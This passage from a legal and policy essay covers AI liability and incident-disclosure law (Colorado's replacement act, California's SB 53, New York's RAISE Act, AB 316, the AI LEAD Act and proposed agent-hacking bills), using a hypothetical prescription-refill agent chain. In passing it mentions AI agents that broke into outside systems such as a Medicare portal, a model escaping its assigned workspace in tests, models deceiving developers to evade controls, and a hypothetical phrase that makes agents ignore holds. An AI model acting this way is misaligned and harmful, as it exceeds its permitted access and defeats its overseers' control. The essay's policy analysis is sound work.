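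If A knew from the start that its agent dropped one hold in 200, that figure belonged in the documentation. If A discovered the problem a year later, the 90-day notice would have applied only if the errors were discriminatory, for example because the agent mostly dropped holds for patients who spoke little English, and not if they endangered all patients equally.

No developer ever had to send one of these notices. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026, and then xAI sued to block it. LawFuel reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's side on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according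 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law drops the old duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies that build or deploy the systems it covers still have disclosure and record-keeping duties, which only the attorney general can enforce, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. According to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*, deployers must tell people in advance that an automated tool will help make an important decision about them and, if the decision goes against someone, must explain it and offer a human review on request. The explanation is due within 30 days, according to CFO Dive.

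This would do little for the refill patient, whose trouble began when the system approved the refill. Patients might get an explanation when the agent refuses a refill, but not when it approves one too soon.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the replacement also substitutes comparative fault for joint and several liability, and makes developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. M might therefore reduce its liability by leaving prescriptions out of its marketing and contracts, even if it could see that customers were using the model for them.

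### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
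- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as biological weapons or large autonomous cyberattacks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

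The developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the act gives developers only 72 hours to report. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

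M's dose-unit error would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident, even if it killed someone, because the model was wrong but M had not lost control of it. A would have nothing to report either, since it doesn't develop frontier models. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal injured nobody, so the entry alone would probably not have triggered a report.

Neither law requires the developer to tell deployers or victims about an incident, even when it must report one to the state. Members of the public can report an incident to California's office, but they can't get the companies' reports through a records request, according to CalMatters (2025). State legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. From 2027 the office will also publish yearly summaries, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency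 Law for Frontier Models* describes as anonymised. If a summary mentioned only that "one developer" had lost control of a model, A could not tell whether to stop using M's. In New York, an injured person cannot sue under the RAISE Act, according to IRMI, so a patient could not bring a claim based only on a missed 72-hour deadline.

The New York governor's signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified its model. This is fair to M, which may not know what A changed. But the company that made the changes often has no duty to report, so M's account may remain incomplete.

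### AB 316 and the company in the middle

California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. It makes warnings more valuable as evidence, though it doesn't require them. A defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

A, in the middle of the refill chain, can't excuse itself by saying that its agent left out the kidney-test note on its own initiative, or that M's model made the agent do it unprompted. It can say that M knew about the dose-unit error and didn't disclose it, or that the pharmacy's engineers set up B to ignore holds. A therefore needs records, because it has to blame a company and explain what that company did wrong.

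In a California negligence case, each defendant can be liable for all of the patient's financial losses but only for its own share of pain and suffering. Suppose the refill patient has $40,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $60,000 for pain and suffering. The jury puts 55% of the fault on A, 25% on the pharmacy, 10% on M and 10% on the patient, and this time the pharmacy is bankrupt. A could owe 90% of the financial losses ($36,000) and 55% of the pain and suffering ($33,000), or $69,000 in all, before it tries to recover anything from M. If the jury moved 15 points of fault from A to the pharmacy because of a signed "order held" reply, A would owe $9,000 less for pain and suffering but could still have to pay the whole $36,000.

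The law may be easier to get around than it looks. A company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did, and a clever lawyer can often recast the first argument as the second. That would be hard to do if the company's supplier had warned it in writing about that kind of error.

### The AI LEAD Act

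Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers, including for failure to warn. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows the bill still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

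Under *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (Congress Docket), a warning would be inadequate if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The developer would be responsible for risks it knew about or should have foreseen. An adequate warning is one that a prudent person would give to ordinary users. The developer would not have to warn about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to anyone under 18.

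This is close to existing state law, and it leaves open the hardest question about chains, which is whether M could rely on A to tell anyone else. M's ordinary users are engineers at companies like A, and the patient has never heard of M. A court would probably still need something like the *Webb* test to decide that question.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered product, and a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one. A builds its own agent, so A would be a developer along with M. The doctors' practices would be deployers, liable only if they substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says that even then, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss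 it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. A practice that received M's warning through A and forgot about it would face no claim under the bill, though a patient could still sue it for negligence under state law.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that states could keep or pass stronger protections in line with the bill's aims. The Justice Department's approach in Colorado is very different.

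### The Senate proposals after the agent attacks

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The current law is hard to apply to these attacks because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*), and nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to break into anything.

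*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's two main rules. A company that operates an agent would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a "reckless design" standard, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill's rule for developers looks stricter than that, because "should have known" is the language of negligence.

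The reported provisions contain no duty to warn. They also seem to leave state law in place, and they give state attorneys general power to bring cases. But a warning could decide who is liable, because both rules depend on what a company knew. If M emails its customers that its model broke out of its assigned workspace in two tests, a customer that keeps running the model with full internet access can no longer claim it didn't know of the risk. The email also proves that M knew, so M would need good safeguards as well as a good warning. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company whose agents broke out like this could plead ignorance.

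Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that current law doesn't force AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their most advanced models. California's law covers a small part of that gap, since it applies when someone gains access to a model's weights and a person is hurt. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July that would require leading AI companies to report incidents.

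Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that people authorise to act for them online, would instead require disclosure to the user. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists duties that include getting the user's specific consent before handing authority to another agent and keeping real-time records that the user can review. Under these duties, if the refill patient's own assistant had placed the order through A's agent, the patient would have known that A was involved and could have looked up what the assistant sent. The draft controls who may join a chain more than what its members must tell one another, but it is the only one of these proposals that regulates the handoff between agents.

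### Should deployers or the state hear first?

The best reason to notify deployers is that they can act at once. A can add a unit check the same afternoon, whereas a state office has no access to A's software. Suppose M's 60 prescription customers handle a total of 50,000 refills a day, and the dose-unit error affects one refill in 100,000. On average, one patient would get a wrong dose every two days. If M waited 15 days to tell its customers, seven or eight patients would get a wrong dose. If it waited 90 days, as Colorado would have allowed, about 45 would. A report to the state on the first day would prevent none of these errors unless the state passed it on.

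There are good reasons to tell only the state about some problems, though. If a certain phrase in an order made every agent built on M's model ignore holds, an email to 5,000 customers would soon reach somebody willing to exploit the phrase. Early suspicions are also often wrong. If M looks into 40 possible faults a year and four are real, telling every customer about each one would mean 36 false alarms, and most customers would stop reading the warnings. A public office can also notice that three developers have reported the same fault, which A could not.

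Companies may also be franker in private because, as VandeHei and Allen observe, candid public warnings can become evidence against them. Evidence law reduces this risk slightly. In federal court, a patient generally can't use a warning sent after their injury to prove that the company should have warned sooner, although patients injured after the warning can use it. California's courts don't apply their version of the rule to strict liability claims.

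The secrecy argument is strong for flaws that an attacker could exploit, but weak for the dose-unit error, which nobody can easily exploit and which A can guard against as soon as it knows. Keeping the error from A would mainly protect M's reputation.

### Disclosure in stages

M doesn't have to tell everyone everything at the same time. For the flaw with the secret phrase, it could proceed like this:

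1. Within a day of confirming the flaw, M gives the state the full details. It tells affected deployers what could go wrong and what to do: "Orders may go out despite a hold. Have a pharmacist approve each one until further notice."
2. Once M has a fix, it sends deployers the fix and an explanation they can test.
3. After 90 days, M publishes the details, unless the state agrees that this is still too dangerous.

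Security researchers already work in a similar way. Google's Project Zero, for example, usually gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The first stage above goes further because deployers can often protect people before the maker has a fix.

The first message has to be specific enough to act on without helping an attacker, and sometimes no wording can do both. Telling customers to reject orders with attachments would show an attacker where to look. But a message that gives no reason is easy to ignore, especially for a company that approves 200 refills an hour. M should at least name the danger, which the label on Raymond Gomez's flint did not do.

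M also shouldn't decide alone which flaws are too sensitive to explain, because it would be tempted to include every embarrassing one. A public office could approve each delay for a short period, after which M would have to ask again. If an agent has already entered someone's system, the owner should be told in the first stage, with enough detail to know which passwords to change.

California could amend SB 53 to provide for notices to deployers. The law lets the state share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but has no matching provision for deployers. A small amendment could let the Office of Emergency Services order that deployers be notified. A larger one would be needed to widen the list of reportable incidents, which does not currently cover errors such as a model misreading micrograms.
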